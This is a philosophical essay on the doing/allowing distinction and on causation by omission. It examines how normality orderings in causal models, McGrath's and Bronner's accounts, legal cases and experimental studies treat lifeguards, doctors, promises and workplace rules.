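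Now suppose he is a lifeguard on duty. It is normal for a lifeguard to rescue a swimmer in difficulty, so the witness is more normal than the actual world. His omission therefore becomes a cause, and under the cause rule he does the harm. Most people would say that he failed in his duty and culpably let the swimmer drown, but that he did not drown the swimmer.

The same problem arises with every duty to prevent harm. If someone ought to have prevented a harm, the world where he prevents it is more normal by that standard, so under the rule he did the harm. Nobody could then wrongly allow harm. Jones, who watched his six-year-old cousin drown in the bath, would have done harm just as Smith did, and Rachels could not have used the two men to compare killing with letting die.

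The rule also misclassifies some cases of doing harm as allowing it. A hangman who pulls the lever on a court's orders does what his job requires. If legal rules set the ordering, the world where he refuses is less normal than the actual one, so by the rule he merely allows the prisoner to die.

Shelly Kagan once suggested, similarly, that moral features of a situation help determine whether someone has killed. He was struck that nobody accuses a surgeon of killing when she permissibly cuts into a patient's heart and the patient dies. Byrne, in *MAKING Metaphysics*, objects that a person who breaks a window has broken it whether or not doing so was permissible. He adds that the wind breaks a branch if it buffets it until it snaps, but not if it frightens a bear that then jumps up and down on the branch. Permissibility cannot explain that difference, because the wind never acts permissibly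 or impermissibly.

The departure rule has the same difficulty if the lifeguard's duties set his default. It avoids the difficulty if the default is inertial, meaning what happens when the agent keeps still. Not rescuing is then the default for both the lifeguard and the passer-by, so both allow the death.

### McGrath and Bronner on causing

In *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, McGrath (2002) uses a similar case to reject the view that making something happen is the same as causing it. Harry, a professional bodyguard whose job is to protect Dick from flying stones, fails to catch one. If any omission is a cause, this one caused the bump on Dick's head, but Harry only allowed Dick to be hit. The chapter containing this argument has the same title as her later paper, *Causation and the making/allowing distinction* (2003).

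On her own account, an agent makes an outcome happen if the agent causes it by connection, which is roughly an unbroken chain of causes like the one from a throw to a bruise. An agent allows an outcome if the agent causes it by omission, or by disconnection, which means stopping something that would have prevented it. A husband who signs a form telling doctors not to resuscitate his wife acts, but he causes her death only by disconnection, so he allows it.

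Norms have a more limited role in McGrath's theory than in the cause rule. She argues in another chapter that an omission causes an outcome only if, by some standard in force, it would have been normal for the omitted action to prevent that outcome. Norms therefore help determine whether Harry caused the bump, but not whether he made it happen.

Making and allowing overlap. A man who bombs a dam makes the villagers downstream drown, but he also removes the barrier holding back the water. Even a bullet through the heart stops processes that were keeping the victim alive. McGrath concludes that almost every morally interesting case of making something happen is also a case of allowing it, so the useful contrast is between making harm happen and merely allowing it.

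McGrath doubts that this contrast matters morally. In her test, Jim must press a red or a green button to avoid electrocution, and he gets $10 for pressing red. In one version, the red button drops a stone on Harry. In the other, the stone is already falling, and the green button would raise a screen to protect him. Jim presses red in both versions, knowing what will happen, and McGrath finds his conduct no worse in one than in the other. But Quinn's reply to Rachels applies here too. Ten dollars doesn't justify pressing red in either version, so comparing them does not show whether making the stone fall would need a stronger justification than letting it hit Harry.

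*Two Ways to Kill a Patient* (Bronner 2018) might seem to defend the cause rule, because Bronner identifies a narrow sense of "cause" that applies only to doing harm. In the broad sense, causing as difference-making, an act causes a death if the patient would otherwise have lived. A doctor who writes a do-not-resuscitate order may cause a death in this sense, but nobody thinks she has broken the rule against causing patients' deaths. Bronner infers that this rule forbids only causing in the narrower sense, causing as doing.

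Bronner defines a narrow sense of "cause" by the line between doing and allowing. Something causes a death in this sense if its involvement falls on the doing side. This explains what doctors mean when they deny causing a death by withdrawing treatment. But we can't also use the definition to find where the line falls, because we must already know that to apply it. The cause rule infers doing from causing, and Bronner's definition gives no support for that inference.

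### Eight hard cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing collects cases that have caused problems for earlier accounts. Quinn used the two cases about Henry against Jonathan Bennett's theory.

- **Absent actor:** An actor does not turn up, and the audience has to go home.
- **Direct debit:** A donor phones to cancel a payment that would have saved a starving child.
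- **Immobility 1:** If Henry keeps completely still, dust will settle on a tiny circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would prevent it. Henry keeps still.
- **Immobility 2:** If Henry moves at all, a motion detector will set off an explosion that kills Bill. Henry moves.
- **Sitting on a chest:** A man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. Any movement would let her breathe, but he keeps still and she suffocates.
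- **Sassan:** An assassin named Sassan shoots Victor dead. Baxter, a second assassin, was watching and would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated.
- **Franz:** Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death, which is standard practice in the Gestapo. If he had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same.
- **Unfed child:** A parent does not feed a child, who starves.

For the cause rule and the threshold rule, the table treats doing one's duty as normal where a duty applies. Where none applies, it treats whatever usually happens as normal. If duty and what usually happens conflict in a way that changes the result, the table gives both results. For the departure rule, the default is keeping still.

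| Case | Usual verdict | Cause rule | Departure rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent actor | Disputed | Does: he had to appear | Allows: staying away is inaction | Does: a strict duty gives 1 |
| Direct debit | Allows | Does: donors rarely cancel | Does: phoning is an action | Does: cancelling is rare, so near 1 |
| Immobility 1 | Allows | Does: people rarely keep completely still | Allows: he keeps still | Does: stillness is rare, so near 1 |
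| Immobility 2 | Does | Does by duty; allows by habit | Does: he moves | Does by duty (1); allows by habit (near 0) |
| Sitting on a chest | Does | Does: he should get off | Allows: he keeps still | Does: a strict duty gives 1 |
| Sassan | Does | Does: not shooting is more normal | Does: shooting is an action | Does: shooting is rare and forbidden, so 1 |
| Franz | Does | Does by morality; allows by Gestapo practice | Does: torture is an action | Does by morality (1); allows by Gestapo practice (near 0) |
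| Unfed child | Allows | Does: parents must feed their children | Allows: not feeding is inaction | Does: a strict duty gives 1 |

All three rules give the right verdict on Sassan. Bennett's theory says that an agent does harm if most of the ways he could have moved would have avoided it. Most of the ways Sassan could have moved would still have left Victor dead, because Baxter would have fired, so the theory implies that Sassan merely allowed the death. Woollard argues in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that accounts of this kind wrongly assume that the agent's behaviour must make the difference to whether the harm occurs. Causal models let us drop that assumption. If we hold fixed that Baxter didn't fire, the death depends on Sassan's shot. I think this is the clearest contribution causal models make to the debate, and it doesn't depend on norms.

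Franz's case has the same structure, but here statistical norms can give the wrong result. If 95 in 100 officers in his position would torture the victim, his act has a strength of 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. If one passer-by in ten would attempt a dangerous rescue, a passer-by's failure to attempt it has a strength of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Any threshold low enough to count Franz as doing harm must count the passer-by as well. Moral norms would raise the strength of Franz's act to 1, but they would also raise the strength of the lifeguard's failure to 1, the same as a murderer's act.

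Halpern and Hitchcock's own way of grading causes looks more promising for the lifeguard. If someone pushes the swimmer in while the lifeguard watches, the best witness for the push is an ordinary day with nobody in difficulty. The best witness for the lifeguard's omission still contains the push, so the omission is a lesser cause. But when a parent doesn't feed a child, the best witness for that omission is also an ordinary day, on which the parent provides a meal. When an enemy pulls away a safety net after someone has jumped from a burning building, the best witness for that act still contains the fire and the jump. If we count the unusual events that remain in each witness, the parent's omission outranks the enemy's act, although the parent lets the child die and the enemy kills. Moving the threshold cannot help, because the two cases are ranked in the wrong order.

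The absent actor would favour the cause rule if, as Foot thought, he spoils the performance and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. McGrath replies that he may spoil it *by* allowing it to be spoiled. We often use causal verbs for allowings, as when someone dashes another person's hopes by not answering an email. McGrath's reply seems right, so the example supports the cause rule less than it first appears to, and the departure rule is left with two clear errors, the direct debit and the man on the woman's chest.

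Bennett would add a third. On his theory, Henry does harm in Immobility 1, since nearly any movement would have saved Bill. He thinks people judge otherwise because keeping still is very rarely the only way to bring about a harm, so they treat all stillness as allowing. This would explain the usual verdict on Henry, but people do not treat all stillness as allowing. They judge that the man on the woman's chest does harm, though he keeps as still as Henry.

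### Using two orderings

The lifeguard causes trouble because the cause rule asks one ordering to do two jobs. A natural repair is to use an inertial ordering to separate doing from allowing and a prescriptive ordering, based on what people ought to do, to decide which allowings are causes. The procedure has three steps:

1. Use the HP definition, without norms, to check whether the harm depends on the agent's conduct.
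2. Apply the departure rule with inertial defaults. If the harm depends on a departure from the default, the agent does harm. If it depends on the default, he allows harm.
3. If he allows harm, check whether the witness is more normal than the actual world on the prescriptive ordering. If so, his omission is also a cause.

| Conduct | Departs from the inertial default? | Breaks a duty to prevent the harm? | Verdict |
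|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a non-swimmer into deep water | Yes | Not needed | Does harm |
| Hanging a prisoner on a court's orders | Yes | Not needed | Does harm |
| Lifeguard fails to rescue | No | Yes | Allows harm and is a cause |
| Passer-by avoids a dangerous rescue | No | No | Allows harm and is not a cause |

The lifeguard can now be a cause of the death even though he only let it happen. Likewise, the parent allows the child's death and is a cause of it. The hangman kills even if the law requires him to. The verdict on Franz no longer depends on his colleagues' habits.

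The third step requires a witness that is strictly more normal than the actual world, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock also accept one that is equally normal. On a purely prescriptive ordering, a passer-by who is permitted but not required to attempt a rescue does nothing abnormal whether or not he attempts it, so his omission would be a cause if an equally normal witness were enough. Halpern's worry about votes in an election does not arise, because the repair applies the stricter requirement only to allowings, and casting a vote is an action.

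The repair also sensibly handles people who fail to undo what they have done. Suppose a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and does not warn the victim before he drinks in the afternoon. If we give the poisoning and the silence separate variables, she does harm by poisoning the tea and allows harm by keeping quiet. Her silence is a cause because she has a duty to warn him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Nathan Hanna's suggestion that she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But she may not deliver the warning if that means driving over an unconscious person who is blocking the road. Her silence therefore seems worse than an ordinary failure to help but not as bad as a new killing. The repair gives her silence a status between the two, but it gives the lifeguard's omission the same status and doesn't determine how strong either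 duty is.

McGrath's theory has a similar division. She uses norms to identify which omissions are causes and connection to identify makings, whereas the repair identifies makings by inertial defaults.

### Still bodies and absent agents

The man on the woman's chest remains a problem, because if his default is to keep still, he counts as allowing her to suffocate. We could instead make absence his default. His variable would then have three values (absent, still and moving), so the departure rule would need rewording. Under the new rule, an agent does harm if the harm is avoided when we set his variable to the default, and allows it if the harm is avoided only at some other value.

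This version gives the right result, because the woman would breathe if the man were not there. It also keeps the usual verdicts on Henry. Without him, the dust would still settle in Immobility 1, but nothing would trigger the detector in Immobility 2.

The change also helps with one of Byrne's examples. Annie jumps out of the way of a runaway trolley, and it kills Ben, who was behind her on the track. If her default is to keep still, her jump departs from it and she kills Ben. If her default is to be absent, she merely allows his death, since the trolley would have hit him without her there. Byrne agrees she does not kill him, but thinks she would if she removed a separate barrier protecting him. The new default also gives that result, since the barrier would have stayed in place without her.

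Philosophers had already tried to tell doing from allowing by asking what would have happened if the agent had been absent. The case of Franz was a counterexample, because Hans would have tortured the victim if Franz had been absent. The HP definition avoids this objection by letting us hold fixed the fact that Hans did not act.

### When someone withdraws help

Using the agent's absence as the default does not solve the direct debit case. If the donor had been absent at the moment of the call, the payment would have gone through, so under the rule she still does harm. The same problem arises with a ventilator. According to what Bronner calls the Standard View, a doctor who switches one off at the patient's request lets the patient die. But if the patient's enemy sneaks in and presses the same switch, he kills the patient. In each case the machine would have kept running without the intervention,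 so an inertial default gives the same verdict.

We might instead take the default from medical practice, so that a doctor does harm only if she interferes with the normal course of events. Bronner shows why this fails to separate withdrawing treatment from ordering others not to start it. Doctors normally give a treatment that would save a patient's life, so an order not to resuscitate interferes with the normal course and counts as killing. One could reply that doctors do not normally resuscitate a patient when such an order is appropriate. But they also do not normally continue ventilation when withdrawing it is appropriate, so by the same reasoning, switching off the ventilator only allows the patient to die. Whether each act counts as doing or allowing therefore depends entirely on how we describe what is normal.

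Another option is to treat everything the agent has done for the victim as one course of conduct and compare it with no involvement at all. If the donor had never set up the payment, the child would have starved, so cancelling it counts as allowing. The doctor who started the ventilator gets the same verdict. But so does a lifeguard who pulls a drowning swimmer to shore and then throws him back, since he would have drowned without her. She plainly does harm, and Bronner uses this example to show that undoing a rescue can be more than ceasing to help.

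McGrath's account of connection has the opposite problem. In her example, Mary puts a cheque for a charity in her mailbox, has second thoughts and tears it up. She prevents the money from saving a child, but no unbroken chain connects the tearing to the child's death, so she merely allows the death. The donor who cancels her direct debit should get the same verdict, which is the one most people want. But McGrath also says that if Ernie is ready to catch Fred and Gert pushes Ernie out of the way, Gert's push is not connected to Fred's fall, so Gert merely allows Fred to fall. Under the departure rule, Gert does harm, which seems better, but so does Mary.

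Mary and Gert each remove something that would have saved a person, but Mary withdraws her own help while Gert blocks someone else's. Kamm's theory uses this difference. She argues that in a case of letting die, the victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help at that time. This suggests a default in which the agent gives no current help but otherwise leaves the victim as he is. Under this default, the child starves without Mary's money, Fred lands safely in Ernie's arms, and the swimmer on the shore stays alive because he no longer needs the lifeguard.

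To apply this default, we have to decide what counts as the agent's current help. Jeff McMahan holds that an agent who withdraws a barrier to harm merely allows the harm only if he provided the barrier and it either needs more from him or is not yet working. Woollard suggests that removing a barrier counts as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim. These answers can differ about a safety net that stays up by itself but still belongs to the firefighter who put it there.

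They also matter for medical devices. Bronner thinks that a doctor who deactivates a patient's artificial heart kills the patient, even if switching off a ventilator only lets a patient die. In both cases, a doctor turns off a machine that is keeping someone alive. The verdicts may differ because an implanted heart belongs to the patient in a way that a hospital's ventilator does not. If so, the inertial ordering must include rules about who owns what, even though it was meant to separate doing from allowing without relying on what people owe each other.

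## Statistical, prescriptive and policy norms as sources of defaults

A causal model can distinguish a lifeguard from a passer-by only if the modeller knows what each ought to do. Even a default of leaving things alone depends on who owns a ventilator or a safety net. Information about duties and ownership can come from several sources, which sometimes conflict.

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe 2009) distinguishes statistical norms, which describe what usually happens, from prescriptive norms, which concern what ought to happen. Its prescriptive norms include morality, law, institutional policies, and the proper functioning of machines and organisms. Halpern and Hitchcock also consider what is typical of a kind. For example, flying is typical of birds because it is characteristic of them, not only because most birds fly.

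| Source | What fixes the default | Who can check it | If the information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often members of some group behave this way | Anyone with records | Nobody can count a first-time event |
| Typical of a kind | What is characteristic of the kind | People who know the kind well | An unfamiliar kind has no typical behaviour to compare |
| Moral duty | What people ought to do | Anyone can argue about it, but nobody has the final say | Disputed worlds may be incomparable |
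| Law | Statutes and court decisions | Lawyers, and finally judges | Both acting and not acting are permitted, so neither is the default |
| Institutional policy | A rule the institution has adopted | Anyone who can read it | Nobody has an assigned task |
| Proper functioning | What a part is for | Engineers or biologists | Without a known function, nothing counts as a malfunction |

Statistical norms depend on which group the modeller chooses to count, even though they look the most objective of the three. For example, a driver's usual speed may be unusual for the town. Frequency can also conflict with what is normal for a kind of thing. McGrath points out that it is normal for tadpoles to grow into frogs, although most are eaten before they can.

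When people lack one kind of information, they often substitute another. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that we predict what others will do partly by assuming they will choose the best option, and that we assume a common practice is probably acceptable. The substitution can go badly wrong. Halpern and Hitchcock note that less than a century ago, teachers often forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hands, as if everyone ought to do what most people do.

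### Normal conditions in the law

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave normality a central place in *Causation in the Law*, long before anyone added it to structural equations. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, explains their view that a cause is essentially something that interferes with the normal course of events. They thought ordinary people pick out causes by contrasting abnormal conditions with normal ones, and free, deliberate human action with everything else.

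Hart and Honoré said that what is normal is often "an artefact of human habit, custom, or convention". This let them treat omissions as causes. If someone drives in the dark without lights and crashes, the missing lights are a cause because drivers normally switch them on, a default that exists only because people adopted the practice.

Critics such as Jane Stapleton and Richard Wright reply that judges who appeal to common sense to limit a defendant's responsibility are deciding legal policy. They think courts should ask openly about the scope and purpose of the rule the defendant broke. Lipton, in *Causation Outside the Law*, reports Hart and Honoré's contrary claim that the line between causes and mere conditions is often a matter of fact. Both sides can be partly right. It is a fact that drivers switch on their lights, but a court still has to decide which facts of this kind to use.

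The 2013 United Kingdom Supreme Court case R v Hughes shows how much depends on which norm sets the default. An uninsured man was driving safely when a car on the wrong side of the road hit him head-on, killing its driver. Prosecutors charged him with causing death by driving while uninsured. By the standard of insurance law, he should not have been on the road, so the world where he stays at home is more normal and his driving counts as a cause. The court instead required some fault in the way he controlled the car. Summers reports that it distinguished conduct that merely "sets the stage" from conduct that is instrumental as a matter of common sense. The law alone therefore doesn't settle the default, because a person can comply with one law while breaking another.

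### McGrath's dilemma

McGrath gave norms a more precise role in *Causation by Omission: A Dilemma* (2005). In her example, Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. The plant would have lived if either man had watered it. Common sense counts only Barry's omission as a cause. But the obvious difference between the men is Barry's promise, and it is hard to see how a promise could affect what causes a plant to die. So it seems that either no omission is ever a cause, or far more omissions are causes than anyone believes.

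Some philosophers accept that far more omissions are causes than people usually mention. David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett held that it may be true, but inappropriate to mention, that omissions like Carlos's are causes. McGrath replies that people do more than keep quiet about Carlos. If asked, Alice would sincerely deny that he caused the death.

Helen Beebee accepts that no omissions are causes, and thinks people confuse causing an event with explaining it. Barry's omission helps explain the death because we learn from it that Barry did not prevent the death by watering. But we learn the same sort of thing about Carlos from his omission, so Beebee's account does not explain why people treat the two men differently.

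McGrath then looks for a feature that would select the right omissions, and rejects three candidates:

- **What nearly happened.** Larry promises to water plants because he enjoys seeing them die. A neighbour, Andrew, almost walked past Alice's window, and would have noticed the drooping plant and saved it. Andrew came closer to preventing the death, but Larry's omission is a cause.
- **Moral duty.** A hit man's failure to shoot Mr. Big is a cause of Mr. Big's boarding a plane, although he had no duty to shoot. An alarm clock that doesn't ring can cause someone to be late, and clocks have no moral duties.
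- **Reasonable expectation.** Larry plants evidence that innocent Iris will water the plant. It is now more reasonable to expect Iris to do it than Larry, but the omission that causes the death is still Larry's.

These examples count against relying on probability or morality alone. McGrath uses a broader idea of what is normal. On her account, an omission causes an event if both occur and, had something prevented the event, it would have been normal for the omitted action to prevent it. She also lets causation continue down a chain. If the plant's death kills a bug that feeds on it, Barry's omission causes the bug's death too, although nobody promised to look after the bug.

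### What counts as normal for McGrath

McGrath uses "normal" to mean what is supposed to happen according to some standard. People are supposed to keep promises, alarm clocks to ring on time, and hearts to pump blood. Regularities can set standards too. Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant. One week he forgets, and it dies. He had no duty to the plant, but his habit is enough to make his omission a cause.

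Standards can conflict. Lobsters are supposed to be on the ocean floor according to biology, but in the tank according to the practices of a fish shop. McGrath therefore requires only that whatever would have prevented the outcome be normal by at least one standard actually in force. Larry's promise makes his failure to water the plant a cause, however often he lies. A habit can also supply the standard. If Larry usually lies about his age but tells the truth for once, his not lying causes a friend to put a forty-first candle on his cake.

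She considers the objection that this notion is too varied and vague to belong in a theory of causation. She replies that correctness is just as varied. Chess moves, beliefs and ways of beating eggs can all be correct or incorrect by their own standards, yet we understand what correctness is.

Another objection is that causation is a natural relation and contains nothing normative. McGrath replies that nature has standards too, and that Newton discovered how it is normal for bodies to attract one another. This reply is less convincing, because a body cannot disobey a law of gravity in the way that Barry can break his promise, so the law does not set a standard in the same sense.

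McGrath also acknowledges that her proposal lets something far away and long ago, such as an ancient promise, affect whether an omission is a cause. She leaves open how far causation can depend on such outside facts.

Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, raises a more technical problem for the claim, which many people attribute to McGrath, that only abnormal absences are causes. In some revolvers, the user first cocks the hammer, and a catch called the sear holds it back against a spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear away, and the gun fires because the sear is no longer blocking the hammer. That absence is normal, since the sear should release the hammer when someone pulls the trigger. The claim therefore seems to be false.

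McGrath's actual proposal gives the right result for this gun. If the gun had not fired, the normal explanation would be that nobody pulled the trigger and the sear held the hammer back. But in a double-action revolver, one pull of the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it, so the sear could stop the gun from firing only by malfunctioning. Blocking the hammer is therefore not a normal way for the sear to prevent the shot, and McGrath's proposal wrongly implies that the sear's failure to block it is not a cause of the shot.

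The revolvers are also a problem for McGrath's account of doing and allowing, in which an agent who merely removes an obstacle to harm allows it. If one person cocks a single-action revolver and another pulls the trigger, the second person only removes the sear. Her account seems to imply that he merely allows the victim's death, although he plainly kills the victim.

### When frequency and duty disagree

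The philosopher Jonathan Livengood describes a neighbour who promises to water the flowers, although everyone knows she is unreliable. Her failure to water them is statistically normal, but it is abnormal by the standard that people should keep their promises.

Suppose she keeps one such promise in ten. The theories treat her differently:

| Way of combining the norms | Is her omission a cause? |
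|---|---|
| Use only her own record | No, because not watering is her default |
| McGrath: one standard is enough | Yes, because she promised |
| Beckers and Vennekens: a strict norm replaces the statistics | Yes, with the maximum strength of 1 |
| Hitchcock and Knobe: form one overall judgment of normality | Probably, but less than for a reliable neighbour |

Livengood asked whether people could avoid moral responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock's hunch is that such a person stays just as blameworthy, while some causal responsibility shifts to the homeowner. They think the right normality ordering depends on both experiments and moral argument.

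Hitchcock and Knobe can explain this shift. They argue that we single out causes because they are suitable places to intervene. A student who fails a test may think about drinking less the night before, but not about arranging for a lion to eat the teacher. For the homeowner, finding another neighbour may be easier than reforming this one. It would be sensible to do so before her next holiday, but that does not weaken her complaint about the broken promise.

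The neighbour's reputation for negligence does not excuse her, and it makes her less of a cause only if the modeller judges frequency by her own past behaviour. If the modeller instead counts everyone who promises to water flowers, and most of them do it, her omission is statistically abnormal too.

Statistical and prescriptive norms also conflict when a wrong is standard practice. In Knobe and Fraser's story about the office pens, administrative assistants are allowed to take pens and professors are not, but both groups usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down a message. If frequency sets the defaults, taking a pen is as normal for Smith as for the assistant. The world where he leaves the pen is then less normal than the actual one, so his taking it is not a cause. Only the department's rule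 distinguishes him from the assistant. Experiments can show which of these norms people use, but not which they should use.

If every factory along a river dumps waste and the fish die, a frequency norm makes dumping the default for each factory, so no factory's dumping counts as a cause. The more widespread a wrong is, the less likely the people who commit it are to count as causing harm under this norm. A prescriptive norm avoids this result, but applying it requires deciding what the factories ought to do.

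### Spilled petrol and degrees of fault

Lawyers have a ready-made way to rank some departures from what people ought to do. Halpern and Hitchcock use the legal scale of *mens rea*, or guilty mind, which runs from the least to the most culpable:

1. Reasonable: the person behaved as a prudent person would.
2. Negligent: the person should have been aware of the risk.
3. Reckless: the person knew what harm the action might cause.
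4. Intentional: the person meant to cause the harm.

They treat more culpable conduct as less typical, and apply this to the case in which Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Let AN be 1 if Anne is negligent, AS be 1 if she spills the petrol, BC be 1 if Bob carelessly fails to notice it, BM be 1 if he is malicious, BT be 1 if he throws the cigarette, and F be 1 if there is a fire. The equations are

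AS = AN

BT = max(BC, BM, 1 − AS)

F = min(AS, BT).

The second equation means that Bob throws his cigarette if he doesn't notice the petrol, if he wants a fire, or if there is no petrol.

Suppose first that Bob is careless, so AN = 1, BC = 1 and BM = 0. If we set AN to 0, there is no petrol and no fire, but Bob is still careless. If we set BC to 0 instead, then BT = max(0, 0, 0) = 0 and there is no fire, but Anne is still negligent. Since Bob's carelessness is more typical than Anne's negligence, the world with only his carelessness is more normal than the world with only her negligence, which makes Anne's negligence the better cause.

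If Bob is malicious, the calculation is the same with BM in place of BC, but the ranking reverses.

| Bob's state of mind | Fault that remains without Anne's negligence | Fault that remains without Bob's fault | Better cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Bob's carelessness | Anne's negligence | Anne's negligence |
| Malicious | Bob's malice | Anne's negligence | Bob's malice |

Recklessness falls between these two cases on the scale. Bob is reckless if he sees the petrol and doesn't want a fire, but throws the cigarette anyway. Recklessness is more culpable than negligence, so his conduct is again the better cause.

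Hart and Honoré defended the law's stronger result, that Bob's malice stops Anne's negligence from being a cause at all. They relied on the principle that a free and informed act that exploits an earlier event breaks the causal connection, even if the act was probable. Frequency could not support this principle, because in a town where arsonists regularly look for spilled petrol, malice might be statistically more normal than Anne's negligence, and her negligence would become the better cause again.

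The scale is also limited because it measures guilt without regard to whether a person acted. If a caretaker sees Anne's petrol and deliberately leaves it there, hoping for a fire, and Bob then carelessly drops his cigarette, the scale ranks the caretaker's intentional omission above Anne's negligence as a cause. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, examines Andrew Simester's contrary view that an omission can cause an outcome but cannot relieve another agent of causal responsibility for it. If Simester is right, lawyers need to distinguish intervening from failing to intervene, as well as rank guilty minds.

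### Policies that an institution can rewrite

Policy norms are easier to check than most moral norms because institutions usually write them down. Anyone who reads the department's rule can see that Professor Smith broke it, without knowing whether the receptionist later ran out of pens. But the department can change the rule whenever it likes.

Let PT be 1 if Smith takes a pen, AT be 1 if the assistant takes one, and PO be 1 if the receptionist has a problem. The equation is PO = min(PT, AT), and all three values are 1. Under the existing rule, the world where only the assistant takes a pen is more normal than the world where only Smith does, so Smith's act is the better cause. If the department had reserved the pens for professors instead, the assistant's act would be the better cause, even though both people's actions and the equation would be the same.

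Policies can have an even larger effect on omissions. A hospital with 100 doctors could adopt any of three rules, and under each of them Billy might go without his medicine and stay ill:

| Hospital's rule | Omissions that breach it |
|---|---|
| One assigned doctor must treat Billy | 1 |
| Every doctor must make sure Billy gets his medicine | 100 |
| No doctor has a duty to treat Billy | 0 |

If the policy alone sets the prescriptive ordering, these are also the numbers of omissions that count as causes of Billy's illness. Whoever writes the policy can therefore change which omissions count as causes. A hospital could keep any of its doctors' omissions from counting by no longer assigning patients. An operator who writes a machine's default can likewise change which of the machine's omissions count.

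Under the cause rule, which treats every cause as a case of doing harm, the hospital's policy could determine whether a doctor harms Billy or merely allows him to stay ill. Under the repair with two orderings, all the doctors allow the illness whatever the policy is, and the policy can change only whether their omissions are causes.

Judging an accident by the policy in force at the time stops an institution from rewriting its rules afterwards, but not from writing convenient rules beforehand. To prevent that, we need standards the institution does not control. McGrath's view provides some protection, because a doctor's professional duty can make her omission a cause even if the hospital has no policy. We can also treat the hospital's decision not to assign patients as a possible cause and judge it by law or morality. Hitchcock and Knobe similarly suggest that a policy may create a moral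 obligation if it is just and serves some social good.

Courts sometimes give an employer's rules serious legal effects, although Greasley (2023), in *How Omissions Aren't Special*, calls it unthinkable that criminal law should concern itself with every failure to prevent harm. In the English case R v Pittwood (1902), a railway gatekeeper left a level-crossing gate open and a train killed a man on the crossing. The court held that the gatekeeper's contract with the railway company gave him a duty to the public, and he was guilty of manslaughter.

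### A rule against causing problems

A rule such as "don't cause problems" is no use for setting defaults, because we have to decide who caused a problem before we can tell who broke the rule. Suppose it is the department's only rule about pens. If we assume that Smith caused the problem and the assistant did not, then only Smith broke the rule. The world where he leaves the pen is then the more normal one, so the model ranks him as the better cause. If we instead assume that only the assistant caused the problem, the same reasoning makes the assistant the better cause.

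The department can avoid the circle by prohibiting a particular action, such as taking the last two pens. It could also prohibit taking pens when this is likely to leave the receptionist without one. Applying that rule requires some causal knowledge, but only about what would probably happen, which people can work out before anything goes wrong. Negligence works the same way. We can judge that Anne should have been aware of the risk of spilling petrol before we decide whether she or Bob caused the fire, and we could judge this even if there had been no fire.

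## Experiments on how norms shift causal and doing/allowing judgments

In the story about the office pens, Professor Smith broke the department's rule and the administrative assistant did not. Joshua Knobe and B. Fraser asked each participant to rate one statement, either that the professor caused the receptionist's problem or that the assistant did, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Cause and Norm* reports an average rating of 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

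The participants did not have to compare the professor with the assistant, and those who rated only the assistant tended to deny that she caused the problem. This counts against the view that people regard every necessary condition as a cause and mention only the interesting ones.

The same pattern appears with omissions. In another of Knobe's stories, a factory's rules say that Lauren must oil the machines and Jane must not. Lauren forgets, Jane doesn't step in, and a machine breaks down. Thirty-five people rated the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown, and the same claim about Jane, on a scale from 0 to 6. The averages were 3.34 for Lauren and 0.37 for Jane. Lauren's score is only just above the midpoint, so people were much surer that Jane was not a cause than that Lauren was. McGrath's theory of omissions predicts the higher rating for Lauren, because only she was supposed to oil the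 machine.

### Blame, tact or causation?

People who seem to be judging causes may instead be judging blame. *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations* (Cushman and Young, 2011) describes an experiment by Mark Alicke about a driver who crashes on a slick road. People rated him as more of a cause if he was racing home to hide cocaine than if he was racing home to hide an anniversary present. Alicke argues that people first want to blame the driver and then interpret the evidence to justify blaming him. Knobe, in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, compares this to prosecutors examining a case in order to get a conviction.

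The philosopher Julia Driver suggested that the explanation might be pragmatic, meaning that it concerns what is appropriate to say. On this view, the assistant did, strictly speaking, cause the problem. But people often ask who caused a problem because they want to know whom to blame, so naming her would be misleading.

Hitchcock and Knobe tested both ideas with stories in which someone or something violates a norm but nobody is to blame for the outcome. They had 3,422 participants, including 327 who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy.

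- **The drug:** An intern needs signatures from a pharmacist and a doctor before giving a patient a drug. Hospital policy forbids using it for the patient's condition because of dangerous side effects. The pharmacist properly confirms that the drug is in stock, the doctor signs despite the policy, and the patient recovers.
- **The wires:** A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. The design says that the black wire should touch it and the red one should not. One day both do.

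| Candidate cause | All participants (1–7) | Philosophers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, who broke the policy | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Pharmacist, who followed the rules | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Red wire, in the wrong place | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Black wire, in the right place | 2.7 | 3.5 |

These results are hard to explain by blame, because nobody can blame the doctor for a recovery, and a wire can't be blamed at all. The philosophers' answers also make it less likely that participants were confusing causation with something else. The drug result is the weaker of the two, because even the doctor's average rating was slightly below the scale's midpoint of 4.

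Knobe also cites a study of people with damage to a brain area important for emotional responses. Like other people, they said a company chairman who didn't care about the environment acted intentionally if he harmed it but not if he helped it. This counts against the idea that a flash of anger distorts such judgments. But the participants were judging intention, so the study is only indirect evidence about causation.

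Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, argue instead that the word "cause" has a moral meaning when people apply it to agents. On this responsibility view, calling someone the cause of an outcome usually means something close to saying that the person is responsible for it. This fits the drug story, since someone can be responsible for a good result. It doesn't explain the wires, but it is a claim only about agents.

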